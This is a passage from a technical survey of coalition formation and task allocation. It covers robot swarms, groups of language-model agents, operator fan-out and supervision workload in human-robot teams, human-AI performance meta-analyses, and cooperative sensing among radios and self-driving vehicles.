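They ran all the tests on single computers, with instant messages and every leader in contact with every other. Real leaders would compute at the same time, which could shorten the 24.5 hours. But GRAPE-S needed far more messages once each robot had its own processor, and the same could happen to LN-GRAPE-S. The two studies' message totals also can't be compared. For 1,000 robots with one of ten capabilities each, Diehl and Adams report 3,000 MB for GRAPE-S, while Pusalkar and Adams report 24 MB.

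Using leaders makes the method more like central planning. If each robot has two of ten possible capabilities, there can be 45 leaders, but if all the robots are alike, a single leader assigns every robot. A true central planner is much faster. *Scalable hedonic coalition formation for task allocation with heterogeneous robots* (2021) reports a method that matches 2,000 robots to 400 tasks in 1.57 seconds. Pusalkar and Adams object that such planners need frequent communication with every robot, which is impractical for very large groups.

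### When robots drop out or links fail

GRAPE doesn't need a separate procedure for re-forming teams, because the robots can continue from their current teams. In the first example, if the robot at B breaks down, one of the three at A moves to B to get 6 instead of 4, and the total is 18 again. If a robot at A breaks down instead, nobody moves.

Jang and colleagues tested this with 160 robots and ten tasks by adding or removing up to half of the robots or tasks. The number of extra moves stayed roughly proportional to the number of robots. Adding robots caused more moves than removing them, since a departure only benefits the robots that remain. Removing tasks caused more moves than adding them, because every robot from a cancelled task has to choose again.

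They also tested the group with up to 80% of the robots, chosen afresh at each step, unable to compute or communicate. The group took longer to settle but needed about as many moves as before. Every silent robot in this test eventually came back, but a robot that breaks down permanently stays on the others' lists, so they don't replace it until they decide it is gone. The designer has to choose how long they should wait. If they give up too soon, they replace a robot that is only out of range, and if they wait too long, a broken robot's task goes undone.

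A broken link can also split the robots into two groups that re-form their teams separately. When contact returns, the list with more changes replaces the other, and the robots in the other group go back to the teams they were in before the split. They can then choose again, but some may have driven across town unnecessarily.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) compares several methods for dividing targets among robots when messages are lost at random, in bursts, or depending on distance. In the random case, the simulation dropped 20% or 40% of messages. The benchmark measures the longest distance any robot has to travel. HIPC's results worsened the least compared with its own results under perfect communication. PI was also fairly steady, but its longest routes were longer than those of every other method under all conditions, so a method that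 is robust to message loss may still be a poor choice.

None of these methods considers what a robot is already doing. Pusalkar (2026), in *Scalable Coalition Formation for Extremely Large Collectives*, proposes an extension of LN-GRAPE-S that would do so when a new task appears, a task's needs change or robots fail. Each leader would rank its followers from least to most disruptive to move, considering first the priority of the follower's current task, then whether the work can be interrupted, whether other tasks depend on it, and how close the follower is to the new task. The leaders would then agree on how many robots each should give up.

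Pusalkar has not built this yet. LN-GRAPE-S also has no way to replace a leader that fails. Losing a leader matters more than losing an ordinary robot because its followers have no other robot to assign them.

### Groups of language models

Software agents can choose their own groups too. Guo, Wu and Yiu (*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, 2026) tested whether agents that run on large language models settle into stable groups. They used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and scored each agent on mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The agents had to form groups to answer questions that needed a mix of these skills, and each group answered by majority vote.

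In each round, the agents looked at the current groups and decided whether to stay or move, but only one agent could move. A run ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues then asked every agent whether it would prefer each of the other groups, or being alone, to its current group, repeating each question three times. They counted the result as Nash stable if no agent preferred to move.

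When the prompt simply asked the agent which group it preferred, 41.8% of runs ended in stable groups. This rose to 58.4% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 73.2% with a prompt by Guo and colleagues that led the agent through each group's skills, gaps, expected performance and coordination costs. Each figure comes from 400 runs. When asked the same question again, agents made the same choice 86% of the time with Guo and colleagues' prompt, compared with 64% with the plain one.

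Mixed groups answered more accurately (81%) than groups built from a single model (68–76%), but they were less stable than groups of only GPT-4 or only Claude agents. Stability also fell as groups grew, from 82% with four agents to 57% with ten.

"Stable" here means that the agents said they didn't want to move, not that they had nothing to gain by moving. Guo and colleagues define a group's value as the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × (group size)^1.3, and each member gets an equal share. By this formula, the six agents would get between 0.51 and 0.57 each by working alone, at most 0.20 each in pairs, and even less in larger groups. The only Nash stable outcome is for all six to work alone, yet the groups in the experiment had about two members on average.

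The test also checks only single moves, as does a similar test in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) for language-model groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) leaves open whether its model always has a core stable outcome.

All three language models are from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to be more consistent and therefore to settle more often, but they haven't tested any. Under their payoff formula, a model that calculated its share correctly would leave every group and answer the questions alone.

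## Teams of humans and robots

A planner can move a robot from one building to another whenever the total value improves, and robots running GRAPE can change teams many times before they settle. People are harder to plan for. A medic can watch only one screen at a time, works more slowly in the tenth hour than in the first, and may refuse to enter a building that the planner values highly. Authority and accountability are also unequal. The medic can order a robot out of the building, but a robot cannot order the medic out, and if someone gets hurt, the medic or the commander will have to answer to the inquiry.

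Researchers have measured the limits on attention in most detail, usually by asking how many robots one person can supervise.

### Fan-out

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use a simple upper bound called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long an operator needs to restore that performance, including the time to work out what the robot has been doing. If neglect time is 60 seconds and interaction time is 20 seconds, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can manage, is 60/20 + 1 = 4. After helping one robot, the operator has just enough time to help three others before the first needs help again.

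The number of robots one person can manage depends on how well the designer needs them to perform. If the designer demands better performance and the neglect time falls to 40 seconds, the same person can manage only three.

An operator with four robots would also have no time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. They add waiting time to the formula:

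fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. In the example, 10 seconds of waiting reduces the fan-out from four to three, and 40 seconds reduces it to two.

Some waiting is unavoidable if robots need help at random times. The table uses the standard queueing model of one repairer looking after several machines. Each robot works for 60 seconds on average before it needs help, and help takes 20 seconds on average, but both times vary randomly.

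| Robots | Average number working, calls evenly spaced | Average number working, calls at random | Average wait with random calls | Operator busy with random calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 seconds | 25% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 5 seconds | 47% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.96 | 12 seconds | 65% |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.38 | 21 seconds | 79% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 32 seconds | 89% |

With four robots, the average wait for help is as long as the help itself. With three, Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives a limit of 60/32 + 1 = 2.9, or about three robots. Three is also the largest number that keeps the operator busy less than 70% of the time.

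Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in a simulated military mission in which one person supervised four highly autonomous aircraft. Including waiting times lowered predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that an aircraft needed them. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% when the automation acted by itself unless the operator intervened. More autonomy therefore doesn't remove the problem, and people can lose track of a situation through boredom as well as overload.

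### Mixed types of robot

For robots of different types, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose an operator has some drones with the times above, and a ground vehicle that also takes 20 seconds to help but can work unattended for only 30. The operator can manage the vehicle with one drone but not with two, because helping two drones takes 40 seconds. Including the vehicle therefore lowers the limit from four robots to two.

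The test is slightly too strict because it assumes that the operator visits every robot equally often. If the operator goes from the vehicle to the first drone, back to the vehicle, and then to the second drone, the vehicle is left alone for only 20 seconds at a time and each drone for 60. This schedule works only if there are no delays.

Fan-out also assumes that the robots do separate jobs. In a rescue pair, a ground vehicle waiting for help may hold up its drone. If each robot works 75% of the time, independently of the other, both are working at once only 56% of the time. When robots depend on each other, a person can therefore supervise fewer of them than the formula suggests, unless the robots can solve some of their problems without help.

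### Why the figures from the field differ

*Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that people steered every rescue robot at the World Trade Center in September 2001 by remote control. Such a robot has almost no neglect time (the time it can work well without attention), so one person can operate only one robot at a time (a fan-out of one).

Murphy and Jennifer Burke later proposed a rule of thumb for rescue work that calls for even more people:

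people = vehicles + payloads + 1

One person drives each vehicle, another operates each payload (equipment the vehicle carries, such as a camera), and one more looks after safety for the whole team. A single robot with a camera therefore needs three people, and four such robots need nine. By the fan-out formula, one person could supervise all four robots.

Fan-out gives an estimate of how many people are needed to keep the robots working, while Murphy and Burke's ratio is based on how many are needed to do the mission safely. Many rescue robots let a person see inside a place that the person can't enter. Better autonomy could replace the driver, but a structural engineer would still have to study the cracks through the camera. Murphy and Burke treat the ratio as a starting point and then look for roles that one person can safely combine or a machine can take over.

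According to *GURU* (2026), the US defence research agency DARPA reported in 2019 that uncrewed military aircraft needed at least one operator each.

Simulations give higher numbers. In a simulated search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 1.66 when the robot couldn't plan for itself and 2.30 when it could. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier work by Olsen and Wood, in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. *FleetScape* (2026) used fan-out to choose fleet sizes for a study of drone inspection. Its drones needed attention about every 263 seconds, and the tasks took 5 to 51 seconds each, which works out at 9 to 12 drones per person.

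*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a 2021 DARPA exercise at a US Army urban training site. One commander at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed drones and ground vehicles that searched buildings and responded to simulated threats. On the main test days the swarm had 81 to 93 physical vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates were above the threshold for overload, and the commanders completed their missions.

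The commander could manage so many vehicles mainly by giving orders to groups. A typical order was to survey a building, and the software picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, and drones with low batteries could automatically swap places with charged ones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that one command to many robots spreads the interaction time over all of them. In the example with a fan-out of four, an operator who commands groups of ten could direct 40 robots.

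This stops working when robots need individual help. Suppose each of the 40 robots gets stuck once every ten minutes and takes 20 seconds to free. Freeing them would take the operator 800 seconds in every 600-second period. At the Army site, one person directed the swarm, but many others kept it running and dealt with many such problems. Some team members changed batteries, others watched for safety hazards, one ran the dispatch software, and the experimenter relayed messages to and from the commander.

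The result is also based on two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Because the headset had no eye tracker, Adams and colleagues used an average from an earlier model for visual workload, which would hide any moment when the commander had too much to look at.

Fan-out estimates can be high even without group commands if the robots rarely need help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to intervene while one robot practised handling objects, and calculated that ten such robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the object. These figures give a fan-out of 33 to 118. But the paper notes that averages don't limit how long a robot might wait or how many might need help at once.

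The interface also affects a supervisor's workload. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes one team's experience in DARPA's underground exploration challenge, which allowed each team only one supervisor. That person's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until small improvements to the interface drastically reduced it.

### Sharing robots between people

A planner with several operators can give each one a separate team or let them share all the robots. Suppose two people look after eight robots, with the same random times as before. If each person has four robots, a robot waits 21 seconds on average. If either person can help any robot, the average wait falls to 14 seconds, because one operator no longer sits idle while the other has a queue. The average number of working robots rises from 4.8 to 5.1.

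That calculation assumes that switching to an unfamiliar robot takes no extra time. It also assumes that both operators can keep track of all eight robots, which is hard. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a study in which 14 pairs of operators each shared eight robots, attributes operators' poor performance to a lack of engagement, of awareness, and of trust in the system and in each other. Separate teams make it clear who is responsible for each robot, but they cause some waiting.

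Operators also differ in how much work they can handle at a given moment. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023) divides camera monitoring between two people according to each person's measured mental load.

### Changes in team size

The effect on a supervisor of losing a robot to another team can depend on what came before. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

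People tended to rate their workload the same or higher when the number of drones fell by two from one clip to the next, and the same or lower when it rose by two, compared with when it stayed the same. These differences disappeared with changes of eight or more. Small changes hardly affected accuracy, but people did worse after an increase of eight and better after a decrease of eight.

If this holds for real missions, taking two drones away from an overloaded operator would bring little immediate relief, though taking eight might help more. The value of a supervisor's team would also depend on what its members were doing a minute earlier, which every planning method described so far ignores, apart from accounting for travel. However, Hunt and colleagues describe the effects of small changes as modest, and the task was only to monitor. They note that in practice software can do most of the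 monitoring, while operators spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

*From One to Many* (2024) found that people thought a task was harder when they had more active robots, especially in longer sessions. It suggests that deactivating some robots could make the task feel easier.

### Matching people to robots whose abilities are unknown

Once a planner has decided how many robots each person gets, it has to choose which ones. People often can't say in advance how well they will work with a robot that is new to them. *A Linear Matching Bandit Approach to Online Multi-Human Multi-Robot Matching* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2026) introduces LinMatch, which learns how well pairs work together from their results. It is a bandit method, like the one described earlier for learning team values.

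In each round, some people arrive and the planner gives each of them one robot from a fixed pool. The planner knows a list of numbers for each person, such as their skills or the demands of their task. Each robot has a matching list of weights, which the planner doesn't know. To get a pair's expected score, multiply each of the person's numbers by the robot's matching weight and add the results. For example, a person with 3 for driving and 1 for first aid, paired with a robot whose weights are 2 and 5, would score 11 on average. After each round, the planner sees every pair's actual score, which includes random variation.

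LinMatch then repeats the following steps:

1. It estimates each robot's weights from that robot's past results and works out a margin of error.
2. It gives every possible pair the highest score that the margin allows.
3. It chooses the set of pairs with the highest total of these optimistic scores.
4. It observes the results and updates the estimates.

Suppose there are two people and two robots, with these estimates:

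| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 6 ± 1 | 5 ± 1 |
| Robot B | 4 ± 3 | 4 ± 1 |

On the estimates alone, the best plan gives A to the first person and B to the second, for a total of 10 against 9 for the reverse. With the optimistic scores, that plan totals 7 + 5 = 12 and the reverse totals 7 + 6 = 13, so LinMatch tries B with the first person. If B is worth only 4 there, more trials shrink the margin, say to ± 1, the optimistic total falls to 11, and the planner returns to the first plan. If B is worth 7, the planner has found a better plan that it would otherwise have missed.

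The planner can choose the pairs quickly with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method. Ten people and 20 robots can pair up in about 670 billion ways, but the algorithm finds the best set in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of robots. It applies here because each robot is in at most one pair, so the planner can calculate each pair's optimistic score separately.

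Guo and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best pairs. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

d × √(M × K × T)

where d is the number of features for each person, M the number of people, K the number of robots and T the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds therefore raises the limit on total regret only about tenfold, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. The best possible dependence on the number of people and features remains open.

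LinMatch was tested only in simulation, with 20 robots and 10 people whose features changed randomly every round. A simpler method, which tries pairs for a fixed period and then sticks to its estimates, did about as well when that period was 16 rounds, but its results varied more. If the estimates are still inaccurate after the trial period, the simpler method's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. LinMatch did best in the long run with a setting that the proof doesn't cover.

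The model fits some real teams poorly. It assigns each person one robot, so it can't represent a drone and a vehicle that are useful only together. The planner must know the relevant facts about each person in advance, including how tired they are. The robots' weights never change, so the model can't account for a person getting better with a particular robot through practice. Learning also requires some people to work with unproven robots, which is more acceptable in a warehouse than at a collapsed building.

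LinMatch also maximises the total score without taking individual preferences into account. Suppose one medic would score 10 with robot A and 8 with B, and a second would score 9 with A and 2 with B. The best plan gives B to the first medic and A to the second, for a total of 17, compared with 12 if they swapped robots. But if medics care about their own scores, the first, who is more versatile, has a reason to object because they would score higher with A.

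### When a mixed group beats its best member

All of this assumes that a person and a machine do better together than apart. The evidence on this comes mostly from people working with software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

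| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Group against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Group against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where the person is better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

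AI usually helped the person, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Two tasks from one of the experiments suggest why. When classifying pictures of birds, the people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

If the person and the AI made independent errors, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the reviews, but the team would still have to know which one to believe. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

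People may learn this if they find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies. Groups that received feedback did slightly better than their best member (g = 0.12), and groups without it did slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared groups with and without it in the same experiment, so something else about those 10 may explain the difference.

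Another option is to combine the answers without letting either side influence the other. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and models made different errors that partly cancelled out.

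These results provide little evidence about robots. Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that the person and the AI could each attempt alone, which excludes cases like a drone that finds a survivor and a medic who treats them. Neither could complete that rescue alone, so comparing the pair with its better member is pointless. The closest evidence comes from only three experiments, in which teams divided the parts of a task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have since become much better, so a person who makes the final decision may now lower the result in more tasks.

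The results are relevant to robot teams in which a person approves a machine's decisions, for instance by confirming that a shape in a thermal image is a survivor. Adding a person to such a team doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who catches rare but very serious errors can still be worth including.

### Whether the stability models fit people

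The models of stable coalitions assume that agents know what each team would give them, but people often don't. The reviewers who lost accuracy by overruling a better machine would presumably also misjudge whether they'd be better off in a team with it. A partition can then look stable because nobody asks to leave, even though some members would gain by leaving. The language-model groups in the last section settled in this way, although their payoff formula favoured working alone.

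The assumption that team members get equal payoffs, which guarantees a stable partition in several models, fits supervisors badly. In the earlier table, a fifth robot raises the average number at work from 2.38 to 2.67, or 12%, which the owner may welcome. But it also keeps the supervisor busy 89% of the time instead of 79%, probably for the same wage, and the supervisor will get the blame if a robot that has waited too long hurts someone. The supervisor therefore has good reason to refuse the fifth robot even if the owner wants it, a disagreement that equal payoffs would rule out.

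People under orders also can't leave freely. A model can represent this with a penalty for disobeying, so that a person moves only if the gain exceeds the penalty. Among the five identical agents discussed under group size, the partition into four and one fails the Nash test only because the lone agent would gain 1 by joining the others. With any penalty above 1, all three partitions in that table pass, including the one with everyone together, which has the lowest total. Under strict orders, almost any partition is stable in this sense, so stability is no longer evidence that the teams are good.

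People under orders can still withdraw in smaller ways. Vaccaro and colleagues describe studies in which people ignored an AI's suggestions because they disliked automation, and others in which people followed suggestions without checking them. A supervisor who distrusts the robots can also end up managing fewer of them. If the robots can work alone for 60 seconds but the supervisor checks each one after 20, the fan-out drops from four to two, whatever team size the commander has ordered.

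Too little checking is also risky. The team in the underground challenge had designed its robots to need very little human contact. At its first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations, and the team then gave the supervisor more ways to intervene. The supervisor's authority to overrule the robots was useful there because the supervisor could see their mistakes.

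If robots have no interests of their own, only the people's consent matters. A simple way to get it is to let people choose their robots in turn. Nobody would then swap their robot for one still available, and nobody can take another person's robot without permission. But the result can be wasteful. If the first medic in the earlier example chooses first, they take robot A, and the total is 12 instead of 17. The planner's assignment raises the total by 5 and leaves that medic only 2 worse off, so a bonus or a lighter shift could make it acceptable to both medics.

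None of the supervision experiments tested such choices. Hunt and colleagues recruited online volunteers, and the two commanders at the Army site generally decided between themselves who took each shift. These studies measured workload and performance among people who had already agreed to take part, so they don't show how often people would refuse a robot, a teammate or a larger team.

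## Collaborative sensing

Groups of sensors are easier to value than teams of people and robots, because a planner can often calculate how well a group would perform from each sensor's detection and false-alarm rates.

### How many sensors to combine

Suppose one sensor detects a survivor 60% of the time. If a second sensor is equally good and the two miss independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so at least one detects the survivor 84% of the time. A third sensor under the same conditions raises this to 93.6%.

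If a single report is enough to raise the alarm, the false-alarm rate rises with group size too. When each sensor has a 5% false-alarm rate, two together have a rate of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and three have 14.3%. The table scores each group by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, in percentage points. The last column also subtracts 6 points for every report that one sensor sends to another, to represent battery power and radio time.

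| Sensors | Detection | False alarms | Score | Score after reporting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 84% | 9.75% | 74.25 | 68.25 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 14.3% | 79.3 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 18.5% | 78.9 | 60.9 |

If reports carry no penalty, the best group has three sensors, because a fourth adds more false alarms than detections. With a penalty of 6 points per report, the best size is two, and above 19.25 points no group is worth forming.

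These figures assume that the sensors miss for unrelated reasons. Suppose rubble blocks the view from one spot 30% of the time, and a camera there finds 86% of the survivors it could see, which gives the same 60% overall. A second identical camera at that spot raises detection only to 69%, and adding more cameras there can't raise it above 70%. A second camera with an independent view raises it to 84%. Even a microphone that detects only 40% of survivors would raise detection to 76% if rubble doesn't affect the microphone, so a weaker sensor of another type can help more than a copy of the better one.

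*Overlapping Coalition Formation for Efficient Data Fusion in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Dang, Dash and colleagues, 2006) describes the same effect in tracking. Combining independent estimates of a target's position gives the sum of their information, but combining estimates that share an assumption, such as a model of how the target moves, gives less.

*LLM-Assisted Coalition Formation for Cooperative Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sarlak, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores this kind of redundancy when choosing which nearby vehicles should help a self-driving car. The program summarises each vehicle's view as a list of numbers. The diversity score for two vehicles is the logarithm of 1 − s², where s measures how similar their lists are. More similar views score lower, since 1 − s² is 0.75 when s is 0.5 but 0.19 when s is 0.9. The program also considers the quality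 and energy use of each radio link. But the diversity score rewards any difference between views, even when one shows a street the car will never enter.

### Radios that listen together

Radio engineers modelled this trade-off as a coalition game. An unlicensed radio may use a licensed frequency while its owner isn't transmitting, so it has to listen for the owner first. If it misses the owner's signal, it causes interference, and if it raises a false alarm, it wastes a free channel. *Coalitional Games for Distributed Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2009) models groups of radios that share what they detect, and *Coalition Formation Games for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2010) develops the model further.

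Each radio sends a yes or no to the head of its group, and any yes counts as a detection. The head is the radio with the lowest miss rate, because its own reading then doesn't have to travel. All members follow the head's decision, so they all get the same payoff, which is the group's detection rate minus a penalty for false alarms:

penalty = −α² × ln(1 − (Q/α)²)

Q is the group's false-alarm rate and α is the highest rate allowed. The penalty becomes infinite when Q reaches α, which Saad and colleagues set at 10%, following a technical standard. In the example, and with perfect reporting, one sensor gets 0.597 and each member of a pair gets 0.810. A trio can't form, because its rate of 14.3% is over the limit. In general, a group can have at most

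ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − P)

members, where P is one radio's false-alarm rate. That allows two members if P is 5% and ten if P is 1%.

Distance matters because a weak signal can change a report of "no" into "yes". If 10% of the second sensor's reports arrive reversed, the pair's detection rate falls only from 84% to 83.2%, but its false-alarm rate nearly doubles, to 18.3%. To keep the false-alarm rate under 10%, no more than about 0.3% of those reports can arrive reversed.

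Groups merge or split whenever at least one radio gains and none loses. Since members of a group always have equal payoffs, a core stable partition exists, but this procedure can fail to reach it. If two radios have paired up and one of them would do better with a third radio instead, it can't leave, because its partner would lose.

In simulations with up to 50 radios around one transmitter, forming groups cut the average chance of missing the owner's signal by up to 88.45% compared with sensing alone. The largest group had no more than five members on average, even when the formula allowed many more. For small networks, an exhaustive central search found partitions with fewer misses but more false alarms. Better individual sensing can remove the reason to cooperate. When each radio listened for much longer, it missed the signal only about 2% of the time by itself, and no groups formed.

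The size limit depends on the alarm rule. *Distributed Cooperative Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2014) uses the opposite rule, in which a radio concludes that the owner is present only if every report indicates it. With fixed thresholds, two of the example's sensors would then detect only 36% of targets. But these radios adjust their sensitivity to the group's size, and in the paper's calculations every extra report helped, though by less each time. Each radio's power and bandwidth for sending reports, rather than false alarms, then limit the group's size.

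### Sensors in several groups

A ground vehicle can be in only one place, but a sensor can send the same reading to many receivers, so sensing groups can overlap. In the model by Wang and colleagues, each radio has its own group, made up of the radios that report to it, and each radio chooses which neighbours to report to. Under the marginal-contribution rule described earlier, a radio gets the value that each of its reports adds to the receiver's group. In simulation, overlapping groups had up to 25% less total error than separate ones.

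Dang and colleagues study sensors that can sleep or face one of four directions. A sensor belongs to the group for every target in its view, so it may belong to several groups at once. The planner must therefore subtract each sensor's cost once, not once per group. Otherwise a sensor that costs 3 to run and watches two targets would be counted as costing 6.

Their fast method repeatedly adds the sensor and direction that raise the total most. With *n* sensors, it is guaranteed to reach only 1/*n* of the best total, but on random problems with 4 to 20 sensors, the best total was less than 1% higher on average. More recently, *Federated Digital Twin Construction via Distributed Sensing* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used overlapping groups for sensors that feed several servers at once. Each server builds part of a virtual model of a real place.

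### Collecting data with mobile agents

Overlap is harder when the agents have to travel. *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2010) considers drones or mobile base stations that collect data from scattered sites, such as surveillance cameras whose radios can't reach the central receiver. The sites are also players in the game and can choose which group to join.

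Some agents in a group are collectors, which visit the sites in a loop and transmit the data that has built up at each one. Others are relays, which hover between a site and the receiver. If a packet gets through directly half the time, and signal strength falls with the cube of distance, one relay halfway raises the success rate to 84% under the paper's formula. A group with more sites carries more data, but the time between visits to each site is longer, so the payoff trades off throughput against delay.

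Agents and sites change groups until the result is Nash stable. In simulations with 5 agents and up to 25 sites, the average payoff was at least 30.26% higher than when each agent got an equal share of the nearby sites. All the agents in this model belong to one operator, so stability mainly replaces a central planner, as in GRAPE.

### How vehicles form groups in SGCP

Self-driving cars have a more urgent reason to share, because at a busy crossing a van can hide a cyclist from one car while another car sees the cyclist clearly. Many such cars carry lidar, a laser scanner that records its surroundings as a cloud of points. Sharing the raw points gives the best accuracy but can take over 100 megabits per second per link, while a list of detected objects takes less than a kilobyte per object. *SGCP* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by having vehicles share raw points within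 small groups and broadcast their detections to everyone nearby.

The system divides the ground into squares 10 metres wide. Detection accuracy in each square rises with the density of points and then levels off, at about 2 points per square metre. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curve to simulator measurements. A simple curve with a similar shape is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1.5 × density)

as a share of the maximum, which reaches 95% at a density of 2.

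A group's value is the accuracy its members gain by pooling raw points instead of sharing only their results. For each square, this gain is the accuracy with everyone's points combined minus the accuracy of the member with the best view. The table applies the simple curve to two vehicles and one square.

| Density from first vehicle | Density from second vehicle | Accuracy, results only | Accuracy, raw points | Value of the group |
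|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Pooling helps most where several vehicles have a partial view of the same place. If only one vehicle can see round a corner, it adds nothing to its group's value there, because all the vehicles get its detections anyway. Zhang and colleagues say that the value favours members who see a place from different angles, but the formula counts only points, so two scans of the same side of a van count as much as scans of opposite sides.

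Every vehicle starts alone. The vehicles then take turns, each joining the nearby group of fewer than four where its points would add the most accuracy. The score for joining is never negative and includes no penalty for sending data, so it doesn't discourage large groups. The cap of four limits group size, as false alarms and power limits did for the radios.

The system multiplies the score by the share of the vehicle's future view that will overlap the area the group needs to see. This should discourage groups that will soon separate, but the system predicts only half a second ahead. At the simulated speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, a vehicle moves at most 17 metres relative to the group in that time. Its sensor reaches 50 metres, so the adjustment probably rules out few groups.

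Each group then elects as leader the vehicle with the lowest value of

0.7 × distance from the group's centre + 0.3 × difference from its average velocity

This score adds metres to metres per second, so the choice of units can change which vehicle leads. The lowest score wins, so a vehicle 10 metres from the centre with a speed difference of 2 metres per second, which scores 7.6, loses to one 6 metres away with a difference of 10 metres per second, which scores 7.2. If speed were measured in kilometres per hour, the first vehicle would win.

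Ten times a second, the leader finds the squares where no vehicle yet has enough points and ranks its members by how much they could add there. It gives members radio channels in that order until the group's share runs out. It then combines the points, detects objects and broadcasts the results.

### Whether the groups settle

Zhang and colleagues state that the groups reach a Nash stable partition, because the total value of all groups rises until no vehicle would gain by moving. The joining rule as printed doesn't guarantee this, since a vehicle never compares a new group with its current one.

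Suppose three vehicles can each see part of the same square. The first joins the second, then the second joins the third because that scores above zero. The third joins the first, the first joins the second again, and the cycle repeats forever. In the simulations, the groups settled within three rounds, so the program presumably included a comparison that the printed version lacks.

That comparison alone would not be enough, because the joining score differs from the change in group value. Suppose the first vehicle covers a square at a density of 0.5, the second covers it equally well, and a fourth can't see it but needs to know what is there. The first vehicle scores 0.25 for joining the second and 0.53 for joining the fourth, so it prefers the fourth, although the two would have no value as a group. The claim would hold if each vehicle instead compared its marginal contributions to the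 value of its old and new groups.

### What the simulation measured

The test used a simulated city crossing with 100 vehicles, about 20 of which had lidar and could communicate. The researchers compared SGCP with four alternatives:

- each vehicle works alone;
- a central program picks radio links at random, avoiding conflicts;
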